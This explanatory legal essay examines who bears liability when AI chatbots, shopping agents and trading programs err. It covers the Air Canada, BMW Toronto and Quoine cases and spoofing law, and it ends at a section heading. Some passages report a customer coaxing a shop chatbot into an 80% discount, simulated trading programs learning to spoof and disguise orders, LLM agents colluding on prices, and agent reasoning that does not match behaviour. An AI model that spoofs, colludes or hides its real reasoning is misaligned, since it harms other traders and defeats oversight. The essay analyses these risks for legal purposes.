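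If the customer figures are roughly right, relying on a chatbot for an ordinary question is reasonable even when the model guesses often. How much a customer should check depends on what is at stake. With a 1 in 84 chance of losing the money, a customer who relies on the chatbot for a C$650 refund risks about C$8 on average, which is too little to expect research from someone whose grandmother died that day. Someone about to move a £50,000 pension because of one reply risks about £600 on average and ought to ask a person first.

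English law has long been lenient towards people who relied on a false statement they could have checked. Since *Redgrave v. Hurd* (1881), people who enter a contract because of a false statement have not lost the right to cancel it merely because they passed up a chance to discover the truth. In a negligence claim, a court can reduce the damages for the claimant's carelessness instead of rejecting the claim.

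The wide range of guessing rates is more damaging to the company. Customers seldom know which model is answering them, and even those who do are unlikely to have seen its score. The company chose the model and could have compared the scores first. If it picked one that guesses often and added no safeguard, such as passing uncertain questions to staff, the published test is evidence that it was careless. The rule on negligent misrepresentation therefore still works, because people still reasonably trust a business about its own policies, but a court now needs evidence about how the business chose and tested its chatbot.

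### What a disclaimer can do

Since the Legal Statement appeared, the law firm Shoosmiths has advised organisations to tell users that a chatbot is AI-powered and that its output may be inaccurate. A&O Shearman reports that a provider who clearly labels the output as AI-generated, and disclaims having reviewed it, is less likely to count as the maker of the statement. A notice also gives customers a reason to check the output. Some risk remains, because the provider may still imply something about how it developed or tested the chatbot.

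Disclaimers are most convincing when the company is only passing information on. A library that offers a general-purpose chatbot for research can fairly say it doesn't know whether the answers are true. Air Canada could hardly say this about its own refund policy, since it wrote the policy and customers have nobody better to ask.

A warning under every reply also doesn't help customers spot the wrong ones. In the customer example above, 83 of every 84 answers are correct even at the higher guessing rate, so customers soon learn to ignore the warning. Moffatt's claim would have been much weaker if a notice beside the answer about refunds had told customers to read the linked page before buying because the chatbot can get deadlines wrong. The airline could easily have added that notice once it knew that this answer was a problem.

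Companies can't rely on the wording of a disclaimer alone. English consumer law does not let a business enforce an unfair notice against a consumer, and a court would probably look at how the business used the chatbot. If customers had no other way to ask a question at night, and the chatbot gave them firm deadlines and links to forms, a small-print warning not to rely on the chatbot would be unlikely to protect the business.

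### When an agent can bind the company

A promise raises the question of whether the agent had authority to make it. In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has permitted. An agent has apparent authority to bind the principal when the principal's conduct has led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent is authorized.

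Suppose a car dealer tells a new salesman never to sell a car for less than $20,000, and he sells one for $19,000. He lacked actual authority to sell at that price, but the sale still binds the dealer because the salesman had apparent authority. The dealer had given him a desk, a badge and contracts, $19,000 is an ordinary price for the car, and the buyer had no way to know about the limit. If the salesman had sold the car for $50, apparent authority would not cover the sale, because the buyer would have had good reason to doubt that the dealer had agreed.

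A human agent agrees to act for the principal, owes the principal loyalty, and may have to compensate the outsider after exceeding the authority the principal gave. A chatbot does none of these things, so it doesn't fit this legal relationship well. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)*, a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, does the same. Its official comment calls an "electronic agent" a tool with "no independent volition of its own" and treats the user as generally responsible for the results.

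Under agency law, a company may not be bound when an employee exceeds his authority. That limit doesn't apply if the chatbot is treated as a tool, because whatever a tool produces counts as its user's own act. The limit then has to come from contract law, where an offer means what a reasonable person would take it to mean, and a customer can't take advantage of a price he knows is a mistake. Courts could also apply the test for apparent authority by analogy. In most cases, the result under either approach would depend on whether the customer could honestly and reasonably have thought that the company meant what the chatbot said.

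The most quoted American case on a promise made by a computer is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst*, decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit in 1972. Alfred Bockhorst's car insurance lapsed in August 1969 because he hadn't paid. At 12:45 a.m. on 4 October he hit and killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for a new premium and told State Farm's local agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or the time of payment. The company's computer reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, 44 minutes before the crash.

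State Farm blamed the "unyielding and unimaginative processes of a computer" and lost. The court replied, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." It held that State Farm had given up its right to refuse Bockhorst cover while it had all the facts. By 6 October, a claims adjuster and his superintendent both knew about the accident, and the department that issued policies had heard that there was a question about cover. The company still posted the reinstatement on 10 October and said nothing to Bockhorst for more than a month. The holding is narrower than the rule that people often take from the quotation, which is that a company is bound by everything its computer issues.

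The case is therefore strong authority against a company whose staff know of a machine's mistake and let it stand, but it offers less help to a customer whose chatbot conversation no employee has read. The court assumed that a computer acts only on information and directions from its programmers, which is a poor description of a language model that offers a discount nobody told it to offer. But the company chose to let the model talk to customers, which is reason enough to hold the company responsible for the model's promises when customers reasonably believe them.

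The court also took Bockhorst's honesty into account. It distinguished the earlier cases that State Farm relied on because the customers in those cases had hidden a loss until the insurer issued the policy, while Bockhorst had concealed nothing.

### An honest customer and a persistent one

In June 2026 a man named Giacomelli contacted BMW Toronto about selling back his 2021 X3. A representative called Quinn offered him C$27,162.79 by text, with "no money owing, and no cash back". According to The Autopian, which drew on reporting by the broadcaster CBC, he asked for C$28,000. Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in at 3:30 to "lock in" the deal. A sales consultant then called to withdraw the offer and explained that Quinn was a chatbot.

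The chatbot had confused the amount Giacomelli owed on his loan with the price the dealership would pay, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). The offer was reportedly about C$7,000 too high. OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) records that the dealership honoured it after media scrutiny. No court therefore had to decide whether Giacomelli could rely on the offer.

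Giacomelli had a good case on authority. The dealership had given its chatbot a human name and let it negotiate prices and book appointments, and he apparently thought he was dealing with a person. The price was about a third too high, but many sellers don't know exactly what a dealer will pay. An offer that matched his loan might have looked odd, but the wording about no money being owed made it sound like a deliberate offer to clear the debt.

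He would have had more trouble proving there was a contract. Asking for C$28,000 was a counter-offer, which normally ends the original offer. "Sounds reasonable" could mean yes, or that they would discuss it at 3:30. A dealer would also usually expect to inspect a car before buying it. BMW Toronto could have made these same arguments about a human salesman.

A British customer had a much weaker claim. According to dev.ua, the owner of a small online shop wrote on a legal advice forum that the customer had persuaded the shop's chatbot to give him a 25% discount, then bargained it up to 80% and ordered goods worth £8,000. If £8,000 was the full price, he expected to pay £1,600. The owner cancelled the order, and the customer threatened to sue.

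Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* analyses the dispute as a question of apparent authority. The chatbot had no actual authority to give discounts, and the customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to produce a coupon code. According to the owner, the customer got the chatbot to demonstrate its arithmetic, then asked it for percentages off an imaginary order, and then acted impressed.

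If a human assistant agreed to the discount after an hour of bargaining, that would be fairly good evidence that the shop allowed it. An assistant who gave 80% off without permission would expect to lose his job, so very few would do it. A chatbot's agreement is much weaker evidence. In the next table, 30% of shops allow a 10% discount and one in 1,000 allows 80%. A human assistant without permission agrees to one request in 10,000, and a chatbot without permission agrees to one in 20. Both always agree if the shop allows the discount.

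| Invented figures, per 100,000 requests | 10% off | 80% off |
|---|---|---|
| Shop allows the discount | 30,000 | 100 |
| Human agrees without permission | 7 | 10 |
| Chatbot agrees without permission | 3,500 | 4,995 |
| Chance that a human's agreement is genuine | over 99.9% | 91% |
| Chance that a chatbot's agreement is genuine | 90% | 2% |

A customer who gets 10% off from a chatbot can reasonably believe that the shop meant it, but one who gets 80% off should suspect a mistake, especially after pushing for an hour. The doctrine of apparent authority can handle both cases because it protects only reasonable beliefs. The test stays the same, but the relevant facts now include the transcript, the usual discounts in that trade, and whether the customer knew he was talking to software. A customer who thinks "Quinn" is a person is entitled to reason as if a person had agreed, so a company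 that hides its chatbot behind a human name is more likely to be bound by what the chatbot agrees to.

The shop may have a simpler defence, because under many online shops' terms no contract exists until the shop confirms dispatch. If this shop had such terms, the owner could have cancelled the order without discussing the chatbot. The case of the 25% discount is harder to decide than that of the 80% discount, because shops sometimes offer 25% off to win an order.

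There is little English guidance on these disputes. The Legal Statement deals with false statements but excludes the formation of contracts by AI, as Whittaker points out. He also noted in July 2026 that very few cases on AI liability had reached the courts. Claims worth a few hundred or a few thousand pounds often settle, especially after a journalist gets in touch.

### When the customer's own agent buys the wrong thing

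Customers now have their own AI agents. Suppose a woman in Denver asks her agent to book a flight to San Jose, meaning the city in California, and it buys a non-refundable ticket to San José in Costa Rica. The airline's system has sold exactly what the agent requested.

The starting point would be the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to act or respond "without review or action by an individual". Two such agents can make a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. The official comment explains that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. An order her software places is therefore hers, just as Quinn's offer was the dealership's.

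Under the Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. To do so, she must promptly tell the other side that she didn't intend the order, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't contract out of this rule.

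The woman could have cancelled under this rule if she had clicked on the wrong San José herself, on a website with no confirmation page, but she can't use it when her own agent makes the mistake. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws says in its comment that the rule covers only human error, and that an electronic agent's error is a "system error" governed by the general law of mistake. Under that law, she probably couldn't cancel the ticket, because the airline had no reason to suspect a mistake. When both sides use software, it can also be hard to say what either side knew.

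| Who made the mistake | Did the airline's site ask for confirmation? | Can she cancel under the Act's special rule? |
|---|---|---|
| She chose the wrong city | No | Yes, if she acts promptly and hasn't flown |
| She chose the wrong city | Yes | No |
| Her agent chose the wrong city | No | No |
| Her agent chose the wrong city | Yes | No |

The confirmation page is designed for a person to read, since someone who meant California may notice the words "Costa Rica" before paying. An agent that misunderstood her request will probably confirm the same wrong city. An airline can therefore comply fully with the Act without giving her a real chance to catch the mistake.

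A company can test its chatbot on thousands of questions before using it, while the consumer can do little more than give her software clear instructions. This difference weakens the argument that she should answer for her software because the airline did nothing wrong and companies have to answer for their own chatbots. She also bears the loss only because her software made the mistake. The special rule on error assumes that consumers make their own mistakes, so it doesn't protect her.

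The drafters wrote in 1999 that software might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. A court could use that freedom to treat the agent's error as the woman's own under the special rule. But the comment on system errors weighs against this, and the statute refers to an error "made by the individual", so amending the statute would be more secure.

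She may have other remedies. Like the man whose agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos, she could argue that the company behind the agent should have made it ask before spending. In Britain, consumers can cancel most online purchases, though not flights, within 14 days without giving a reason. Some people will dispute the payment with their card company. *Could agentic AI risk more chargebacks for ecommerce businesses?* reports a warning from the firm Chargebacks911 that purchases customers didn't want will lead to more such disputes. If the card company sides with the customer, the seller bears the loss even though it filled the order correctly.

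### Telling the other side about an agent's limits

Many of these disputes would be easier to decide if each side knew what the other's agent could do. A company can state that its chatbot can't change prices. That notice would address the promise the British customer tried to enforce, which a general warning about accuracy doesn't, and would leave him almost no argument that he believed in the discount. It should appear in the conversation, because few customers read a page of terms before asking a question. A cap in the checkout software is better still, because it stops the order from going through.

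A consumer's agent could send its limits with each order, for example a maximum price of $400 and travel only within the United States. An airline that received those limits and sold a ticket to Costa Rica anyway would have reason to know something was wrong. But the airline's system might not be able to read the limits. The consumer would have a much weaker argument if the limits were in a free-text note that the system ignored than if they were in a field that both systems recognise.

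The Act already has a rule that could make such signals effective. If two parties agree to use a security procedure to detect errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. The Act defines security procedures broadly, to include callbacks and other acknowledgements. According to the comment, the rule covers machine errors as well as human ones, so it could protect the woman where the special rule for individuals does not.

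Suppose an airline agrees with the company behind a customer's agent to check every order against the customer's limits and to ask her directly about any order outside them. The agreement also covers the customer. Her agent sends the limits correctly, but the airline skips the check. She could then avoid the contract for the ticket to Costa Rica. If she had set no limit on destinations, the check would have found nothing wrong, and the ordinary law of mistake would apply instead.

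## Deciding whose knowledge counts when trading programs deal with each other

The airline that sold the ticket to Costa Rica had no reason to suspect a mistake, because the price was ordinary and many people fly there. Almost anyone would be suspicious of a sale at 250 times the market price. But when two trading programs make that sale in the middle of the night, nobody sees the price until the money has moved, so a court has to decide whose suspicion counts.

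Unilateral mistake is a contract defence for a party whose mistake the other party knew about or, in some versions, should have known about. It assumes that a person agrees to each trade and would notice an absurd price. The rules against market manipulation assume that traders act with a purpose that a court can infer from their conduct. Trading programs can make each of these assumptions false.

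### The trades of 19 April 2017

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply unilateral mistake to a deal between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it as a market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell so that others can find someone to trade with. By its own estimate, Quoine did about 98% of the market-making on the exchange, using software that took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update that software. The software then stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and the alert for such a failure was off.

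Other traders gradually used up the remaining orders. By 19 April so few were left that the exchange's software began to overestimate the debts of two customers who had borrowed ether, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita. It calculated each debt as the cost of buying the ether back from the offers then available. A borrower who owes 100 ether needs 4 bitcoin at the normal price of 0.04, but 40 bitcoin if the cheapest remaining offer is 0.4. The software therefore flagged the two borrowers as at risk of not repaying, and automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price.

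That price came from B2C2, another market maker. Its software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange, but when it had too few orders, it used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether. It sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for 3,093 bitcoin. At the software's benchmark of $1,200 per bitcoin, B2C2 received about $3.7 million for ether worth about $15,000. The trial judge counted seven trades, and the majority on appeal counted 13. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange didn't check this and sold roughly 3,000 bitcoin on its behalf.

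At 6:15 the next morning Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had written nearly all of its software, emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible. Quoine said in a risk statement on its website that it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not given users enough notice to make this part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to rely mainly on the doctrine of mistake.

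### Why the fallback price was so high

The trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), from the Singapore International Commercial Court, explains how Boonen arrived at 10 bitcoin per ether. His software couldn't run without a starting price, so he gave it one to use in an empty market. The first was close to infinity, and a later one came to about 50 bitcoin. In June 2016 he lowered it to 10, partly because 50 was so high that it would rarely take effect, and partly so that the exchange would not reject the orders. He wanted a price good enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if someone accepted.

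Quoine's expert thought the design was aimed at other people's errors. The software limited how much ether B2C2 could sell in one order, but not how much bitcoin it could receive in return. A minimum order size also kept B2C2's equally extreme offers to buy ether off the exchange, so it could profit from such errors only through its offers to sell. Boonen replied that he regarded ether as the riskier currency and had limited what B2C2 could lose in it. The judge believed him and found the price opportunistic but not sinister. Boonen had known that the market might empty, but had never thought a trade at 10 bitcoin was a real possibility.

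### The majority and the programmer's knowledge

Singapore law has two versions of unilateral mistake. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Equity, a more flexible body of rules, also allows a court to set a contract aside if the other party did not know of the mistake but should have, and acted unconscionably.

Four of the five appeal judges found that there had been no mistake about a contract term. Both programs had worked as their designers intended, and the price was the result. The two borrowers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail, but at common law a wrong assumption like this does not normally undo a contract, and may not do so even when the other side knows about it. In *Statoil* (2008), an English case that the majority cited, a company settled a shipping claim based on the wrong unloading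 date. The other side noticed and kept quiet, and the settlement stood.

The majority considered B2C2's knowledge anyway. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the judges looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that his price "would only ever be accepted" by someone who had made a mistake, and whether he meant to profit from that. They considered his knowledge up to the moment of the contract, so that a person who learns of a fault after writing a program, and leaves it running to profit from the fault, can't rely on having been innocent when he wrote it. To know of this mistake in advance, Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events", and he learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades. Quoine was therefore liable for cancelling them.

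The words "only ever" make the test hard to meet. A programmer who expected four out of five trades at 10 bitcoin to be errors, and the fifth to follow a real market upheaval, would not meet it. Elsewhere in the judgment, the majority say it is enough that the programmer contemplated that a mistake "might arise" and designed the program to exploit it. That is easier to prove, and a later court may have to choose between the two wordings. Boonen wins under either wording, because he hadn't written the program to exploit anyone's mistakes.

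### Lord Mance and the reasonable trader

Lord Mance, a retired UK Supreme Court judge who sat on the appeal, agreed that the common law version did not apply but would have set the trades aside in equity. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, and Boonen could see that nothing extraordinary had happened in the wider market, so the only explanation left was a serious fault. His email showed he had realised this. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and traders who use them have not agreed to be bound by every malfunction. He didn't think Quoine's carelessness should decide the matter, since a mouse eating a cable could have caused the same thing.

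The majority called a similar argument "wholly artificial". The traders had chosen a way of dealing that let nobody check the price before a trade went through, and the judges saw no reason to add a check afterwards. Their concern about certainty was reasonable, because a market maker may resell an asset within seconds of buying it. B2C2's software sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance would protect later innocent buyers, and nobody had argued that B2C2's resales prevented the cancellation.

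The table applies both tests to the real trades and to some variations on them.

| What happened | Majority | Lord Mance |
|---|---|---|
| The real trades | Trades stand | Quoine can cancel |
| Boonen learned of the fault on 18 April and left the program running to profit | B2C2 had the necessary knowledge | Quoine can cancel |
| Boonen chose the price to catch other people's errors | B2C2 had the necessary knowledge | Quoine can cancel |
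| Ether really did rise to 10 bitcoin on every exchange | Trades stand | Trades stand |
| The same fault led to trades at 0.05 bitcoin | Trades stand | Trades probably stand |

Quoine might have lost even if B2C2 had had the necessary knowledge, because the majority left open whether equity helps someone who was mistaken only about how the exchange would work.

### When nobody chose the program's response

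The majority stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, and that it could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. Conventional software usually has both properties, but a trained model may have only the first. An engineer can make a neural network deterministic by freezing it and removing all randomness, without ever having decided how it should respond to an empty market. The majority's test depends on a person having made that decision.

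Suppose B2C2 had used a learning system trained only to make money. The system learned that asking 10 bitcoin in an empty market occasionally made a large profit, and its designer never checked what it did in empty markets. The designer therefore had no actual knowledge of any mistake. Quoine could argue that the designer should have known, much as a claimant in negligence argues that a deployer should have foreseen a harm. But Quoine would also have to show unconscionable conduct, which is difficult when the designer never thought about empty markets. B2C2 would keep the money, and would be in a safer legal position than a company whose programmer had considered empty markets carefully and written down his reasons.

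Singapore's courts treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge. This rule would cover a designer who suspected what the system was doing and avoided finding out, but not one who was merely incurious.

The majority's test is more useful when the company monitored its system. If the company's own reports showed that a large part of the profit came from trades at absurd prices, and it kept the system running for that reason, it had the necessary knowledge before the next such trade. A court would need the test results, the alerts and the messages between staff. The rule therefore *holds with new facts* for a company that monitored its system, but *fails* for one that didn't, because nobody there had the knowledge the test requires.

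Before accepting an offer, an agent built on a language model might write in its working notes that the seller has misplaced a decimal point and that it should buy before anyone corrects the price. If an employee had written that, the employer could hardly deny knowing of the mistake. But the majority's test covers the knowledge of programmers and of people running the program, and in this example no person has read the note. The trial judge expected the law to develop for machines that could be said to have "a mind of [their] own", but did not say how.

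A court could treat the agent's notes as the company's knowledge, but the notes may not reliably show what the agent is doing. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes a study of how closely models' written reasoning matches their behaviour when they set prices. The model that colluded most stated its cooperative aim openly, but the rest of its reasoning was a poor match for its behaviour. The model whose reasoning matched its behaviour best still kept prices above the competitive level. A rule based only on the notes would also favour companies whose agents write less down.

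Lord Mance's test avoids most of this, because the court examines the trade and the market instead of the program. If a learning system sells ether at 250 times the going rate while prices on every other exchange are steady, a reasonable trader would see a fault, whatever the designer had in mind. The court needs records of other prices, the orders on the exchange and any news that night, which are easier to obtain than evidence of what a programmer was thinking years before.

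His test becomes harder to apply when the price is merely odd. A learning system might sell at a loss for a few minutes as part of a sensible day-long strategy, and a human trader who saw only one sale could easily mistake it for an error. Comparing prices with other exchanges could also fail. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that agents trained on similar data, or running the same model, may make the same errors. If many of them misread the same announcement, prices could be wrong on every exchange at once, leaving no normal price for comparison.

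For trades as extreme as those in *Quoine*, Mance's approach is still the better one for learning systems. It keeps one company from gaining a windfall from another's carelessness merely because no person was watching the trades. An exchange that wants more certainty can define in its terms how far from the market a price must be before it will cancel a trade. Quoine had drafted something similar but hadn't properly told its users.

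### Spoofing and the intent to cancel

Contract law can undo a trade without deciding whether anyone behaved badly, but the American offence of spoofing depends on what the trader intended. Congress defined it as making a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before the trade goes through.

Suppose a trader wants to sell ten contracts for slightly more than buyers are offering. He places his sell order, then places large orders to buy 500 at a lower price. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids, and one of them buys his ten contracts. He cancels the large orders, then does the same in reverse to buy the ten back for less.

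Market makers constantly withdraw orders when prices move, so cancelling an order is not suspicious in itself. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* reports that the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit distinguished legitimate traders, who cancel because of something that happens after they place an order, from spoofers, who never intend to let the order fill.

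Michael Coscia had commissioned two programs to trade commodities in this way. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the court upheld his conviction on appeal, for which he had received 36 months in prison. His intent was unusually easy to prove. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017).

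The software's design supported that testimony. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Michael Coscia*, the software withdrew the large orders when a short time had passed, when part of a large order filled, or when the small orders filled completely. A trader who wanted the large orders filled would have had no reason to cancel them as soon as they began to fill. The court concluded that these settings "clearly indicate an intent to cancel", as LexBlog quotes it, and found further support in Coscia's trading record.

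Coscia and Boonen both used programs that followed settings a person had chosen, and in both cases the court could ask why he had chosen them. According to JD Supra, the *Coscia* opinion gives little guidance for traders who use unusual methods but no algorithm designed to move prices. Quinn Emanuel reports that in August 2025, in *United States v. Smith*, the court that decided *Coscia* held that spoofing also counts as fraud. The defendants were three former JPMorgan traders, so that case did not settle the question either.

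### A program that learns to spoof

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes two experiments in which no person asked for decoy orders. In one simulated market, a trading program learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, with profit as its only goal. It could discover and use spoofing as long as it could place and cancel orders at a chosen price. In another simulation, a generative model learned to spoof and to disguise the orders as ordinary market-making.

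A prosecutor in a case involving such a program would have no witness like Park and no list of cancellation rules to show the jury, though the trading record might look the same as Coscia's. When a person repeatedly places large orders and withdraws them just before they fill, a jury can infer that he meant to, because people seldom do something so elaborate and profitable by accident. But a learning program can arrive at the same pattern without anyone at the company knowing.

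The inference becomes reasonable again once someone at the company notices what the program is doing. An employee who sees that the large orders almost never fill, understands why, and leaves the program on has decided to keep placing orders that he knows it will cancel. State Farm was in a similar position when its staff knew of the computer's mistake and let it stand. Until someone notices, the offence as Congress defined it does not fit the company well.

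### Collusion without an agreement

The most carefully studied example of harmful trading that nobody intended comes from Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They simulated a market in which two traders know what an asset is worth and most others don't. Each trader wants to buy while the asset is cheap, but buying pushes the price up for both. On average:

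Profit = own purchase × (true value − starting price − price impact × total purchases)

Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its starting price, and each unit bought raises the price by $1.

| | Each trader buys | Price rises by | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 and 4 | $8 | $16 and $16 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 3 and 3 | $6 | $18 and $18 |
| One breaks ranks | 4.5 and 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

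Both traders do better if neither competes, but each can gain $2.25 by competing for one round while the other holds back. People usually need to talk to each other to avoid doing this. If the traders can punish a cheat by competing for the next two rounds, cheating costs $4 in lost profit and is no longer worthwhile.

Dou and colleagues replaced the two traders with simple learning programs. Each program kept a table of how profitable each of 15 order sizes had been in each of 3,100 situations. It chose orders at random at first, then increasingly chose whichever had been most profitable. It received the asset's current and previous values and the previous price, but had no information about the other program and could not send it messages.

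In a market with little random trading, the programs earned about 75% of the extra profit that a cartel would make, so their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, or $17.50 each instead of $16 in the example above. When the price moved further than usual, both programs traded aggressively for about two rounds before holding back again, which is roughly the punishment that would keep a human cartel together. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit fell to zero.

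In a market with a lot of random trading, a program can infer little from the price about what the other program did, so this kind of punishment can't work. The programs still made extra profits, through what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Sometimes a program placed a large order just as random traders pushed the price the wrong way. It then gave large orders a low score and stopped using them, so it never corrected a score that was due to bad luck. Lucky results had a less lasting effect on the scores, because the program kept using the order until its luck averaged out. Both programs therefore drifted towards small orders without either punishing the other.

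The researchers describe these experiments as a proof of concept. Both programs in the main experiments used the same algorithm and settings. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment, and across all the experiments the programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down. At one round per millisecond, that is between about six hours and 19 months, and few real markets would stay the same for 19 months.

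Newer algorithms may learn to collude much faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two firms setting prices for competing products and found that their programs could reach collusion within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of the simulations, the programs learned to punish price cuts enough to make a one-round cut unprofitable. The simulated market had no random demand, so learning was easier than in the market Dou and colleagues built.

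Language models have produced similar results. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, agents running on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions moved prices up or down. The survey also covers the simulated auctions in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), where sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. Few studies have observed agents trading together in a live market, so nobody can yet say how common this behaviour is outside simulations.

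### What the law against collusion requires

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion". He argues that to collude is to have a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that there was no agreement, communication or intent. They use the word for a result in which traders earn profits above the competitive level and each could briefly earn more at the other's expense.

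Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and investigators look for messages, meetings or other signs of a shared plan. This approach assumes that people can seldom keep a cartel going without communicating. Experiments with human subjects give that assumption some support, but it was false of the trading programs in these simulations. If programs in real markets behave the same way, other investors will lose money, and a rule that requires an agreement will fail because there is no agreement to find.

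Prosecutors might find an agreement if several firms bought their software from the same supplier. Dou and colleagues compare this to a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a shared supplier instead of directly. Firms might have made such an agreement if they bought the program because they knew it would keep them from competing, but probably not if they merely chose the same popular product.

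### Recklessness and failure to supervise

A regulator can reply that it does not need to prove intent or agreement. Some American rules on market manipulation cover recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Registered trading firms must also supervise their business, and they can breach that duty without meaning any harm. However, the spoofing offence requires an intent to cancel, so recklessness alone would not satisfy its wording.

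The reply is convincing for a program that learns to spoof. Researchers have published work on the risk, and a firm can check for it in its own records. If a program cancels 99 of every 100 large orders when they are about to fill, but only 40 of every 100 small ones, someone should ask why. A firm that let a learning program place and cancel orders, and never looked at those cancellation rates, would have little excuse.

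Collusion is harder to supervise. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that no single firm's records can show whether agents are colluding. A program that holds back looks prudent to its own risk manager, who can't tell whether a competitor's program is doing the same. A firm also has no general duty to trade aggressively.

The experiments suggest one check that a firm could run alone. It could simulate an unexpected price move and see whether its program trades aggressively for a round or two, then returns to small orders. This would help detect learned punishments, but not the excessive caution that develops in noisy markets, because the programs in those markets did not respond to such shocks. To detect that caution, a regulator would have to compare several firms' orders with what each firm knew when it placed them.

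American regulators have known for some time that trading programs might collude. According to Dou and colleagues, the Securities and Exchange Commission has warned about this, and Gary Gensler, while chair, said that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. Gensler left office in January 2025, so his remarks are weak evidence of the agency's current view. The Commission has also approved a type of order on the Nasdaq exchange that uses reinforcement learning. A firm accused of recklessness could cite that approval as evidence that using a learning program is not reckless in itself. The dispute would then be about how the firm had tested and monitored its own program.

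## Choosing a repair for a rule that fails

The rule on mistaken trades fails when nobody at the trading firm had the knowledge that the rule requires. The presumption that a rear driver is at fault fails when the driver loses the case before seeing the braking log. The same repair is unlikely to suit both rules. A court or legislature has six main options.

| Repair | Who can adopt it | Problem it addresses |
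|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule and admit new evidence | A judge, under existing law | The court doesn't know what the machine did |
| Move the burden of proof to whoever holds the data | A legislature, or sometimes an appeal court | Only the company knows what the machine did |
| Bar the excuse that the AI acted on its own | A legislature | The company blames the machine |
| Divide fault between developers and deployers by statute | A legislature | The companies push liability onto each other |
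| Drop fault for strict liability | Usually a legislature | Nobody was careless, or nobody can prove it |
| Require machines to act predictably | A regulator, or a business setting its own rules | The machine surprises people |

### Keeping the rule and admitting more evidence

The first option is the easiest and least risky to try, because lawyers already know the rule and a judge who misunderstands the technology gets one case wrong instead of thousands. After a rear-end crash, for example, the judge orders the company to hand over the braking log before deciding whether the usual presumption applies.

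Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a more organised version. A court would examine the goals the system pursued, how it predicted the results of its actions, and what safeguards it had, as proxies for intent, foresight and care. It would then map how people, companies and AI systems affected each other, and use the map to divide responsibility among the people and companies. In one example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and it launches further agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The user's request was lawful, so the court might look instead at who let the system launch agents without limiting what they could copy.

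This should work well for carelessness, because people choose safeguards. It works less well for intent. A program that learned to spoof may optimize only for profit, but a jury that treated this as the firm's intent to cancel orders would convict the firm of a state of mind that nobody there had. The claimant also has to be able to afford the evidence. A log that an expert charges $20,000 to interpret is no use in a $15,000 claim.

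### Moving the burden to the company with the data

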